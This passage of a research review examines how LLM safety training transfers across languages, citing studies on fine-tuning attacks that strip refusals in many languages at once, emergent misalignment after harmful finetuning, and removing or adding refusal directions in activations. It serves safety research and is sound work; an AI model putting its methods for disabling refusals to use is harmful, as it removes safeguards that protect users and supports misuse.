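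A later test adds to the suspicion. Neuwinger and colleagues ran the MultiJail requests on a model released by the RefusEU project, this time trained from the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The attack success rate was 0.0% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese combined, none of which is a RefusEU language. The safety training may have transferred almost perfectly, but a model that refuses almost everything would get the same score.

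### Mixed training languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained on four mixtures of languages, and repeated this with the 70B version of Llama 3.1. The table gives average attack success rates for the higher-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and the lower-resource languages (the other six).

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 8B, all | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource | 70B, all |
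|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Higher-resource only | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 9.1% | 5.1% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

By the paper's own figures, the balanced mixture of all 12 languages was the best of the four for the 70B model but the worst for the 8B model, even though it had 12 times as many pairs as English alone. The paper nevertheless says that this mixture was best at both sizes. Its main conclusion, that training in English is not enough, is also based on the 70B results.

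Replies in the wrong language probably account for part of the difference between the two model sizes. After English-only training, the 8B model answered requests in lower-resource languages in the right language only 47% of the time, while the 70B model almost always did. The 70B results are therefore a cleaner measure of whether refusals carry over. Including the target languages in training helped the 70B model a lot, but the training mixtures also differed in size, so some of the benefit could come from having more data.

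The results for the 70B model trained only in English are also hard to explain with any single factor. Its attack success rate was 3.2% in Czech and 13.5% in Slovak, although the two languages are almost equally distant from English in structure. Czech has more web text, so data share could explain that gap, but it would not explain why the rates were only 8.2% in Lithuanian and 7.5% in Latvian, which have less text than Slovak. The highest rate was 19.8%, in Slovenian.

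Safety training doesn't always transfer, even under favourable conditions. Italian is fairly close to English, uses the same alphabet and has plenty of text, so all four explanations predict good results. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) compared English-only with bilingual supervised finetuning in small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. English-only training sometimes failed to make the models safer in Italian and made some of them worse. Adding Italian data didn't reliably help, and bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other methods. The outcome can evidently depend as much on the model and the training method as on the pair of languages.

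### Languages left out of a larger training set

European languages are a narrow sample. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models on harmful and harmless requests in 44 languages, using supervised finetuning and then DPO, and tested them in 16 languages that this training had left out. Attack success fell almost as far in those as in the languages it covered:

| Model | Covered languages, before | Covered languages, after | Left-out languages, before | Left-out languages, after |
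|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

The exceptions are more informative about the four explanations than the averages are. In Apertus, an open Swiss model, the rate fell from 13.7% to 1.3% in Georgian and from 12.2% to 1.1% in Armenian. Each of these languages has its own script, which no training language used, and Georgian is unrelated to any of the training languages. The rate fell less in two other languages left out of the training set, from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, even though both use the Latin alphabet and Zulu is related to Swahili, which was in the training set.

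Shared script and relatedness would both predict the opposite. Data share predicts the ranking better, because Georgian and Armenian have much more web text than Hausa and Zulu. The ranking is less clear in the other two models. Zulu again had the highest rate after training in Llama (6.4%), but in Olmo its rate (3.2%) was lower than Armenian's (4.3%). The developers of all three models had already done their own safety training, which may have included some of the languages missing from the new data.

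### Where the gap begins

A model could be less safe in a language with little text because pretraining taught it too little of that language, or because later training neglected it. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these causes by giving every language the same safety data. They translated English preference data into four other high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh, a variety of Mongolian), then trained LLaMA-2 7B on the data in all ten languages.

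The study sorted replies to harmful requests into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant text. Its "harmful rate" leaves out the irrelevant replies, which were very common, so the table also gives the approximate share of all requests that the model refused, calculated from the study's averages.

| Model | High-resource: harmful among relevant replies | High-resource: refused, of all requests | Low-resource: harmful among relevant replies | Low-resource: refused, of all requests |
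|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining only | 77.4% | 7% | 80.4% | 5% |
| Supervised finetuning | 57.4% | 16% | 70.6% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 66.0% | 12% | 78.0% | 5% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 58% | 57.0% | 16% |

After pretraining alone, the model refused almost nothing in any language, so high-resource and low-resource languages hardly differed. The gap opened during safety training, which worked much better in the high-resource languages even though every language had the same data. When Shen and colleagues trained on one language at a time, data in high-resource languages helped only other high-resource languages, and data in low-resource languages helped neither group.

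Reinforcement learning undid some of the earlier gains. The study found that a likely reason was the reward model, which scores the model's answers and has to rate a refusal above a harmful answer. It picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages. In low-resource languages such as Igbo and Kamba, it did so 49.4% of the time, about the 50% expected from guessing, so its scores taught the model nothing useful in those languages.

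Shen and colleagues infer that the underlying cause is too little pretraining text in low-resource languages. This is plausible, but poor translation could also explain their results. A fairly small translation model produced all the non-English data for the safety training. If its Kamba translations were bad, the safety training could have failed because of them, even if LLaMA-2's pretraining data had included plenty of Kamba.

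Their direct test of pretraining is also weak. They repeated the supervised finetuning on ALMA, a version of LLaMA-2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than LLaMA-2's in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points.

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) take up the same question in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, after a review of 207 studies. They write that the gap is modest before safety training and "widens sharply" afterwards, but they also trace the problem to a bottleneck in pretraining. Their account is not independent evidence, because it relies heavily on the 2024 study, including its reward model results.

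The two accounts are compatible. The gap appears during safety training, since a model that never refuses has the same refusal rate in every language. Pretraining may determine how much a model can learn from safety data in a given language. The practical disagreement is over whether good safety data in a low-resource language would be enough to close the gap.

Results from Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that this depends on the model. Their training set included Amharic and Yoruba. In Apertus, whose pretraining covered a very wide range of languages, attack success fell from 31.8% to 1.3% in Amharic and from 26.7% to 1.2% in Yoruba. After this training, Apertus refused only 4.3% of harmless Amharic requests, so it wasn't just refusing everything. In Olmo 3 7B, whose pretraining text was mostly English, attack success in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Olmo's rate was probably low before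 the training because its replies made little sense.

The language and the source of the safety examples were the same for both models, so neither distance from English nor safety-data coverage can explain the different outcomes. Pretraining is the most likely reason, although the models also differ in their tokenizers and earlier safety training. RefusEU's results for languages with somewhat more text also fit this explanation. Training in Latvian cut the attack success rate in Latvian from 53.9% to 8.1%, a far better result than LLaMA-2's in Hausa or Igbo.

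In commercial products, weaker safety outside English may also come from the separate classifiers that companies often run to block harmful requests or replies. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear whether the weakness comes from the model, these classifiers or both.

### Less toxic text in 17 languages

English training transfers much better in a task that is related to refusal but simpler. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, had models continue the beginning of a toxic text. They then applied DPO with 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, and repeated the test in 17 languages.

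The study's main measure was the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, training reduced this chance from 46.8% to 3.9% on average. It fell from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya-23 8B. The larger models probably improved less because the researchers adjusted less than 2% of their parameters but retrained all of mGPT. Every model's text became somewhat less fluent.

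Li and colleagues contrast this with the poor transfer that earlier studies had found for refusals. One likely reason is that a model can become less toxic by avoiding certain words and themes, but to refuse, it has to recognise what a request is for and then produce a different kind of reply. The team found 36 neurons in mGPT that promoted toxic words in several languages, and suppressing them reduced toxicity in all 17 languages. Training in English that makes such shared neurons less active has much the same effect in other languages.

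The sample also left out the hardest cases, languages with little text, because Perspective API, which scored toxicity, does not support them. The result is therefore weak evidence about languages such as Hausa or Zulu.

### Sentence retrieval as a possible link

Toxicity didn't fall equally in all 17 languages, and Li and colleagues found a measurement that predicted where it would fall most. They took 200 toxic prompts with translations and recorded mGPT's activations for each. For every prompt in, say, Korean, they looked for the English prompt with the most similar activations. If that was its translation, the retrieval counted as correct. The accuracy for language $X$ is

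$$A_X = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j\ \text{sim}\left(h_i^{X}, h_j^{\text{en}}\right) = i\right]$$

where $h_i^X$ is the activation for prompt $i$ in language $X$, sim measures how similar two activations are, and the bracket counts 1 if the best match is the right one. The team averaged this accuracy over the model's layers. It had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages.

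Toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages, which also had the highest retrieval accuracy. It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues say this is because these four languages are less similar to English and had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.

Close resemblance to English and plentiful pretraining text may both help a model retrieve what it learned in English safety training, by bringing a request's activations nearer to those of its English translation. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It finds that requests in low-resource languages are only weakly connected to the model's English representation of safety.

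This would also explain why, in the RefusEU results, languages that were poor sources tended to be poor targets as well. Leaving out English, the correlation between a language's average as a source and its average as a target is about 0.9, though it falls to about 0.55 if Latvian and Lithuanian are also left out. If a model's activations for Latvian match those for other languages poorly, little should carry over in either direction.

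A regression could test whether linguistic distance and data share matter only because they affect retrieval. If so, they should stop predicting safety transfer once retrieval accuracy is included. Li and colleagues didn't run this test, and 17 languages would be too few for a clear answer because distance and data share are correlated.

Even a strong link between similarity and transfer wouldn't mean that making two languages' activations more similar would improve transfer. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained XLM-R to give translated sentences more similar activations, using four language pairs. They then finetuned it in English on part-of-speech tagging or topic classification and tested it in nine other languages. Similarity generally increased, but accuracy after full finetuning changed by no more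 than 4 percentage points in either direction. Neither similarity nor retrieval reliably predicted whether a model would improve.

Veitsman and colleagues got a different result when they froze the model and trained only a final layer on top of it. Matching whole sentences across languages then raised sentence classification accuracy by 10 to 15 points, while matching only individual words lowered it by 6 to 20. Their explanation is that matching and finetuning change the model in nearly unrelated ways, so finetuning the whole model doesn't build on the better match between languages. XLM-R is a small model, and neither task involves safety. But preference training usually changes the model's internal layers too, so a developer who first improves the match between English and Hausa can't assume that English safety training will carry over better to Hausa.

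## How the loss of safety spreads between languages

Finetuning can remove refusals as well as add them. Developers often finetune an open model after its release, for example to improve its Turkish, and a small amount of harmful data, or sometimes even harmless data, can make the model answer requests it used to refuse. If the model also stops refusing in languages that were not in the finetuning data, the loss of safety has spread between languages. This gives another way to test the four explanations, because Bengali's distance from English and its small amount of pretraining text are the same whether the English examples train a model to refuse or to comply.

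### Harmful training in one language

An early paper, *Shadow Alignment* (2023), showed that models finetuned on harmful data in English alone also lost their refusals in Chinese and French. The attack success rate rose from 19.0% to 98.5% in Chinese and from 17.5% to 92.5% in French.

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, tested more languages. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct on a small set of harmful examples in one language at a time, then tested the models in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Russian and Tagalog. Training in any one language weakened refusals in the others too. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2 after training in English. The last two columns, explained below, concern the model's weights.

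| Tested in | Before | After harmful training in English | After changing only the shared weights | Overlap with the English weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% | 31.7% | 100% |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 22.5% | 90.5% |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 20.0% | 71.4% |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 23.8% | 61.5% |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 29.8% | 67.7% |

The damage was somewhat smaller in Arabic and Bengali. In Bengali, this may be partly because the training also weakened Qwen2's command of the language, and a garbled answer may not count as harmful. Its score on a Bengali knowledge test fell from 50.5% to 42.0%. After English training, Llama's rates of harmful answers were almost the same in Italian (58.4%), Bengali (57.4%) and Arabic (55.2%).

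The rates of harmful answers before training are less certain than they look. Poppi and colleagues put Llama's rate in Bengali at 9.5%, but Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, measured 49.5% for the same model on the same set of requests, MultiJail. Poppi and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed, while Miao and colleagues used one judge. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, Llama had far fewer refusals in Bengali for the training to remove.

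### Shared weights

Poppi and colleagues propose that the loss of safety spreads because languages share the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) that refusals depend on. To test this, they scored each weight by how much its change during the harmful training contributed to harmful answers in a given language, and kept the top 20% for that language. Copying only the changes to these weights into the original model brought its attack success rate in English close to that of the fully finetuned model.

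If $A$ and $B$ are the top-scoring sets for two languages, which are the same size, their overlap is

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}$$

Two random sets would overlap by 20%. In Qwen2, the English set overlapped with the sets for other languages by 62% to 91%, but with a set computed from harmless English examples by only 36%. In the English-trained Llama, the overlap between languages was 98.9%. The weights that ranked highly in every language were also enough to cause much of the damage (fourth column of the table). Turkish was not used to choose these weights, but when Poppi and colleagues copied the shared changes into a version of Llama 3.1 8B that users had adapted to Turkish, its attack success rate in Turkish rose from 2.9% to 19.4%.

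This overlap is good evidence that the languages share something, but weaker evidence that what they share is specific to safety. The harmful examples in each language were translations of the same text, so some of the overlap may come from their content. Comparing harmless examples with their translations would show how much overlap to expect from content alone.

Refusals also depend on weights outside the shared set. When Poppi and colleagues repeated the harmful training with the shared weights held fixed, the model lost its refusals through a second, entirely separate set. Changing only that second set gave attack success rates of 30.5% in English and 30.8% in Bengali, almost the same as before, so there are evidently several ways to break refusals in many languages at once.

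### Emergent misalignment in eight languages

Some harmful training makes a model behave badly on subjects far from the training data, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. This differs from a model no longer refusing harmful requests. Betley, Warncke and Sztyber-Betley (2026) found that models finetuned to write insecure code usually kept refusing openly harmful requests but behaved badly in many unrelated conversations. Models finetuned to comply with harmful requests showed the opposite pattern.

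*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested whether this broader problem also spreads between languages, using Tiny Aya, a family of 3.35-billion-parameter models that Cohere built to work in more than 70 languages. After the models were finetuned on harmful English text, misalignment appeared in all eight test languages: English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. It was strongest in languages whose representations inside the model overlapped more with a direction associated with misalignment.

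The spread to Hausa and Yoruba matters most, because both have little web text and neither is related to English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found that such languages are weakly connected to English safety representations, both for literal translations and for requests adapted to the local culture. That weak connection may be enough for the loss of safety to spread. But Tiny Aya's developers aimed for strong performance across many languages, so its Hausa may be better connected to its English than Hausa is in most models.

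The overlap with a shared direction doesn't explain why some languages overlap more than others. Separate rates for Hindi, Urdu and Marathi would help, because Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar but different scripts, while Hindi and Marathi share a script. If script mattered most, Hindi's rate should be closer to Marathi's than to Urdu's.

Tests of Tiny Aya also need to separate refusals from confused replies. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes an experiment with requests that mixed two languages. Before any harmful training, the model would have scored 96% on a simple safe-or-unsafe measure, but it refused only 66% of the requests. Most of the other "safe" replies were in the wrong language, treated the request as a translation exercise or made no sense.

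### Harmless training in a new language

Finetuning on ordinary, harmless English instructions can also weaken refusals, as *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B. Teaching a model a new language might carry the same risk.

In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) finetuned a Llama 3 model on harmless instructions in Newari, a language of Nepal that the model could not previously write. They trained another copy on an artificial variant of Newari designed to share no vocabulary with other languages. On 100 harmful requests, the Newari model gave 32 unsafe answers in English and 44 in Newari. The other model gave 28 in English and 65 in the artificial language.

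The English figures are hard to interpret because the main results don't include a rate for the model before finetuning. The figures for the new languages are better read as a test of safety transfer than as a loss of safety, since the model could neither answer nor refuse in those languages before finetuning. It learned each language from data with no safety training, and its English refusals carried over only partly. The refusals carried over less to the artificial language, which fits the vocabulary explanation, although that language may simply have been harder to learn.

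When the training data also included translations between English and the new language, unsafe answers in English rose from 32 to 44 out of 100 requests when the new language was Newari, and from 28 to 42 when it was the artificial variant. The first increase is of borderline statistical significance with this number of requests, but the results suggest that connecting a new language more closely to English doesn't automatically keep the model safe in either language.

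Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, did measure the models before finetuning them. They finetuned six small models on translations of the same 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages. The table shows how often three of the models complied with harmful English requests after finetuning in different languages.

| Model | Before | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
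|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Gemma and Llama lost more of their English refusals after training in Hindi than after training in English. If structural distance or a different script limited the spread of safety loss, training in Hindi should have reduced English refusals the least. Qwen3 0.6B showed the opposite pattern, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so it had probably just become a worse model.

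The effect on English did not correlate significantly with how well-resourced the training language was in any of the six models. But with only nine languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so a moderate correlation could have gone undetected.

Larger models changed less, and their safety didn't always get worse. Gemma 3 4B generally complied with fewer harmful English requests after training in another language. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before, which testing only in English would have missed. The Turkish version of Llama mentioned earlier also had a low attack success rate in both English and Turkish before Poppi and colleagues altered it. Adapting a model to a new language can therefore weaken its refusals, but doesn't always.

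### Whether damage spreads further than safety

Harmful training in one language weakened refusals in every language that Poppi and colleagues tested. Safety training has often spread less well. Training LLaMA-2 on safety data in low-resource languages did not make it safer in those languages or in others. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from their review that English safety training does not transfer reliably. If distance from English keeps safety training from reaching Bengali, it should keep harmful training from reaching it too, so distance alone can't explain both results. Data share, script and subword overlap can't explain them either, because they stay the same whatever the training examples contain.

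The strength of this argument depends on how large the asymmetry is, and the evidence for it comes from different models, languages and amounts of data. In Llama 3.1 8B, which researchers have trained in both directions, the asymmetry is much less clear. Training on English refusals made the model safer in all 12 RefusEU languages, though some of the improvement probably came from replies in the wrong language. Safety training failed most clearly in languages such as Igbo and Kamba, which Poppi and colleagues didn't test.

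An asymmetry could also arise because breaking a behaviour is easier than building it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several reasons to expect this: safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, it depends on a small part of the model, and further training tends to pull the model back towards what it learned in pretraining. These reasons explain why a little harmful data is enough to undo safety training, but not why English data should affect Bengali, unless the two languages depend on the same mechanism.

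A simple model shows how a shared mechanism could produce the asymmetry. Suppose the refusal rate in language $L$ is

$$r_L = c_L \times s$$

where $s$ is the strength of a refusal mechanism that all languages share, and $c_L$ is how well harmful requests in $L$ connect to it. Let $c_L$ be 0.95 for English and 0.40 for Bengali. If English safety training raises $s$ from 0 to 1, the model refuses 95% of harmful requests in English but only 40% in Bengali, so safety seems to have transferred badly. If harmful training then lowers $s$ to 0.1, the rates fall to 9.5% and 4%, and the damage seems to have spread everywhere. The connections never changed. Distance or data share could determine $c_L$ throughout, so the asymmetry doesn't rule out either as an important cause of poor transfer.

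Some evidence from inside models supports this account. Miao and colleagues looked for chains of connected units across layers, called pathways, that help produce refusals in both English and another language. Disabling these shared pathways raised Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate in languages other than English from 43.9% to 79.0%, while disabling random ones made almost no difference. Languages that shared more pathways with English were safer to begin with and lost more safety when the pathways were disabled, as the formula predicts. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on individual units and found smaller increases of about 6 to 12 points.

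A shared mechanism should be able to spread improvements in safety as well as damage, and two studies suggest that improvements can also spread broadly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that retraining misaligned models on one task also improved their behaviour on others, though it compared tasks rather than languages. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (2026) reports better safety in several languages after training a model to represent translations of a request more similarly, without using example answers in the low-resource languages. Damaging safety may still take less training than improving it.

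Under the formula, every language should also lose the same proportion of its safe replies if harmful training weakens only the shared mechanism. In the results from Poppi and colleagues, Llama's losses were indeed similar, at 58% in Italian, 55% in Arabic and 53% in Bengali. Qwen2's varied more, at 51% in English, 49% in Chinese, 47% in Italian, 40% in Arabic and 34% in Bengali. Chinese lost about as much as Italian despite its different script and greater distance from English, which fits the training data explanation better than script or distance, although the poorer Bengali replies may account for part of the smaller loss in that language.

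## What happens inside the model when refusal fails

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed in either of two ways. In a recognition failure, its activations don't distinguish the request from a harmless one. In an action failure, they do, but the model answers anyway. *Minionese* (2026) calls these "upstream" and "downstream" failures and adds a mixed category for cases where both signals are weak.

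The explanations of uneven transfer predict somewhat different failures. A model trained on too little Swahili to interpret a request should fail to detect the harm, while one trained on plenty of Swahili but no Swahili safety examples might detect the harm and still not refuse. Linguistic distance, script and subword overlap could cause either failure, because they relate to how closely the model's processing of Swahili resembles its processing of English.

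### Scores and thresholds

To look for a recognition failure, researchers start from the difference $r$ described earlier, the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. They compute it for one language at one layer of the model and scale it to length one, which gives the harmfulness direction:

$$v = \frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

The harmfulness score of a request $x$ is the projection of its activation $h(x)$ onto this direction, and the request may be in a different language:

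$$s(x) = h(x)\cdot v$$

Suppose activations consisted of two numbers instead of thousands. In English, harmful requests average (7, 9) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (6, 8), and dividing it by its length, 10, gives the English direction, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The average harmful request scores $0.6\times 7 + 0.8\times 9 = 11.4$ and the average harmless one scores 1.4. Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 7. The table shows six invented requests in Swahili, scored with the English direction.

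| Request | Activation | Score | Refused? | Score after adding $3v$ | Refused now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 3) | 4.8 | no | 7.8 | yes |
| Harmful B | (5, 3) | 5.4 | no | 8.4 | yes |
| Harmful C | (3, 5) | 5.8 | no | 8.8 | yes |
| Harmless D | (1, 0) | 0.6 | no | 3.6 | no |
| Harmless E | (0, 1) | 0.8 | no | 3.8 | no |
| Harmless F | (2, 1) | 2.0 | no | 5.0 | no |

Every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, so a threshold of 3 would separate them. The model's threshold of 7 is too high for Swahili, so the model answers all six requests. Adding $3v$ to the activations raises every score by 3, and the model then refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones.

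A common measure of separability is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 in this example, and random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if all Swahili scores fall by the same amount, even if the refusal rate drops to zero. A high AUC with a low refusal rate therefore points to an action failure. In a recognition failure, harmful and harmless requests would have similar scores, and no threshold would separate them well.

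Not all refusals depend on a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one safety direction eliminated nearly all refusals on standard safety tests, but left about 30% to 50% of the refusals that models make for other reasons. Treating refusal as a single direction is still a reasonable approximation for dangerous requests.

### Shared directions and uneven separation

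Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages to create the PolyRefuse dataset. When they removed the English refusal direction from a model, it answered far more harmful requests in the other languages too. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had a similar effect. They call a language "safety-aligned" if the model normally refuses harmful requests reliably in it. Yoruba was the clear exception among the 14 languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B stopped harmful answers completely in most languages, but in Yoruba it only reduced them from 58% to 28% of requests.

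If languages share a refusal direction, a different reason is needed for their unequal refusal rates. Wang and colleagues propose that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score. For a single request, it is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance from its activation to others in its own group and $b$ is the average distance to those in the other group. The average over all requests is near 1 for two tight, distant groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. The table compares this score with the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

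| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: answered | Llama: silhouette | Qwen2.5 7B: answered | Qwen: silhouette | Gemma 2 9B: answered | Gemma: silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

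Separation was best in English in every model, as the explanation predicts. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba had the second-highest silhouette score, even though harmful answers were by far the most common in that language. Poor separation by this measure therefore can't be the main reason those models fail in Yoruba.

The silhouette score may also understate how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. It uses distances along every axis, so differences in topic between requests lower it even when one direction separates the two groups perfectly. The AUC along that direction would not have this problem.

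Another result from the study fits a threshold problem better. The activations for harmful requests that the models answered lay between those for refused requests and those for harmless ones. Wang and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between answered and refused harmful requests, then subtracted it from the activations of the answered ones. The models then refused 75% to 100% of them, depending on the model and the language. This test covered six languages, but not Yoruba.

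The similarity of the refusal directions also needs careful interpretation, because before computing each language's direction, the team dropped harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse. They judged this by the first token of the model's reply. The Yoruba direction therefore comes from requests that still tended to trigger a refusal, and we can learn little from it about the many that didn't.

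*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated the analysis in Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages. Before any change, the model answered 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction lowered these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%. The model can therefore refuse in Bashkir and Tajik, but this doesn't show that it recognises harm in those languages, because adding enough of a refusal direction also makes a model refuse harmless requests.

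At layer 30, where the English direction was extracted, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01 (1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). The two were most similar at layers 35 to 40, while Tajik was most similar to English at around layers 20 to 25. A comparison at one fixed layer can therefore miss a signal that the model represents earlier or later in another language.

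### Detected but not refused

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested the two kinds of failure most directly. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and gave 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language to Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource languages and 43.9% in the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource group.

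The team then computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages together. Removing it at a middle layer cut the refusal rate for harmful requests in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so refusal there depends on it. The same direction separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. The AUC was above 0.85 for most of these languages and far above chance for all, including several in which the model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests.

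In all three models, harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages, as in the invented Swahili example. Adding the direction restored many refusals, but low-resource languages needed more of it.

The harmful requests came from safety tests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so the two groups differ in style and subject as well as in harm. The direction may therefore separate them partly by topic. Aziz and colleagues also tested requests from IndoSafety, which native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and related regional languages. A classifier built from the models' activations missed about 5% of the harmful requests, while the unmodified models refused 6% to 16% of them. But the harmless requests in this test were still translations from Alpaca.

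*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) found the same kind of failure with better-matched requests. The study tested Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages, on harmful requests that were each paired with a closely matched harmless one. At a middle layer, the harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. Adding the harmfulness direction at every step of generation made the model refuse 65% of the harmful Indian-language requests it had previously answered but only 4% of the harmless ones, so it evidently had information about harm that had not led it to refuse.

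### Testing the diagnosis by recalibration

If the only problem is a threshold in the wrong place, a few examples in the target language should correct it. Aziz and colleagues tested this without retraining the models. They built a classifier from the activations, using ten directions from the high-resource languages instead of one. If the classifier flagged a request as harmful, they added the harmfulness direction, and otherwise they removed it. They set the classifier's threshold either on high-resource data alone or on that data plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.

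They scored the result by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. The table gives averages over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Unmodified | High-resource data only | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

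The best competing method, CAST, reached 33.6 with the same data, which was no better than the unmodified models' average of 34.0, so the unmodified models are the more useful baseline for judging the improvement. Compared with that baseline, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from about 10% to 12.7%. The models' scores on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed.

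This is good evidence that much of the problem is in how the models use information about harm. If they had represented harmful and harmless requests alike, adding the direction would have increased refusals of both. Llama's fall to 19.0 also fits this explanation. The classifier's threshold was set on high-resource languages, so it labelled too many lower-scoring harmful requests as harmless, and the method then removed the direction that might have made the model refuse them.

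The study's title is nevertheless too strong. After recalibration, the models still refused about 20 percentage points fewer harmful requests than they normally do in high-resource languages. The classifier had missed the harm in 93.7% of Gemma's remaining failures and 32.2% of Qwen's. In the rest of Qwen's failures, the classifier had detected the harm, but the model answered even with the direction added. Llama's failures were split almost equally between these two causes.

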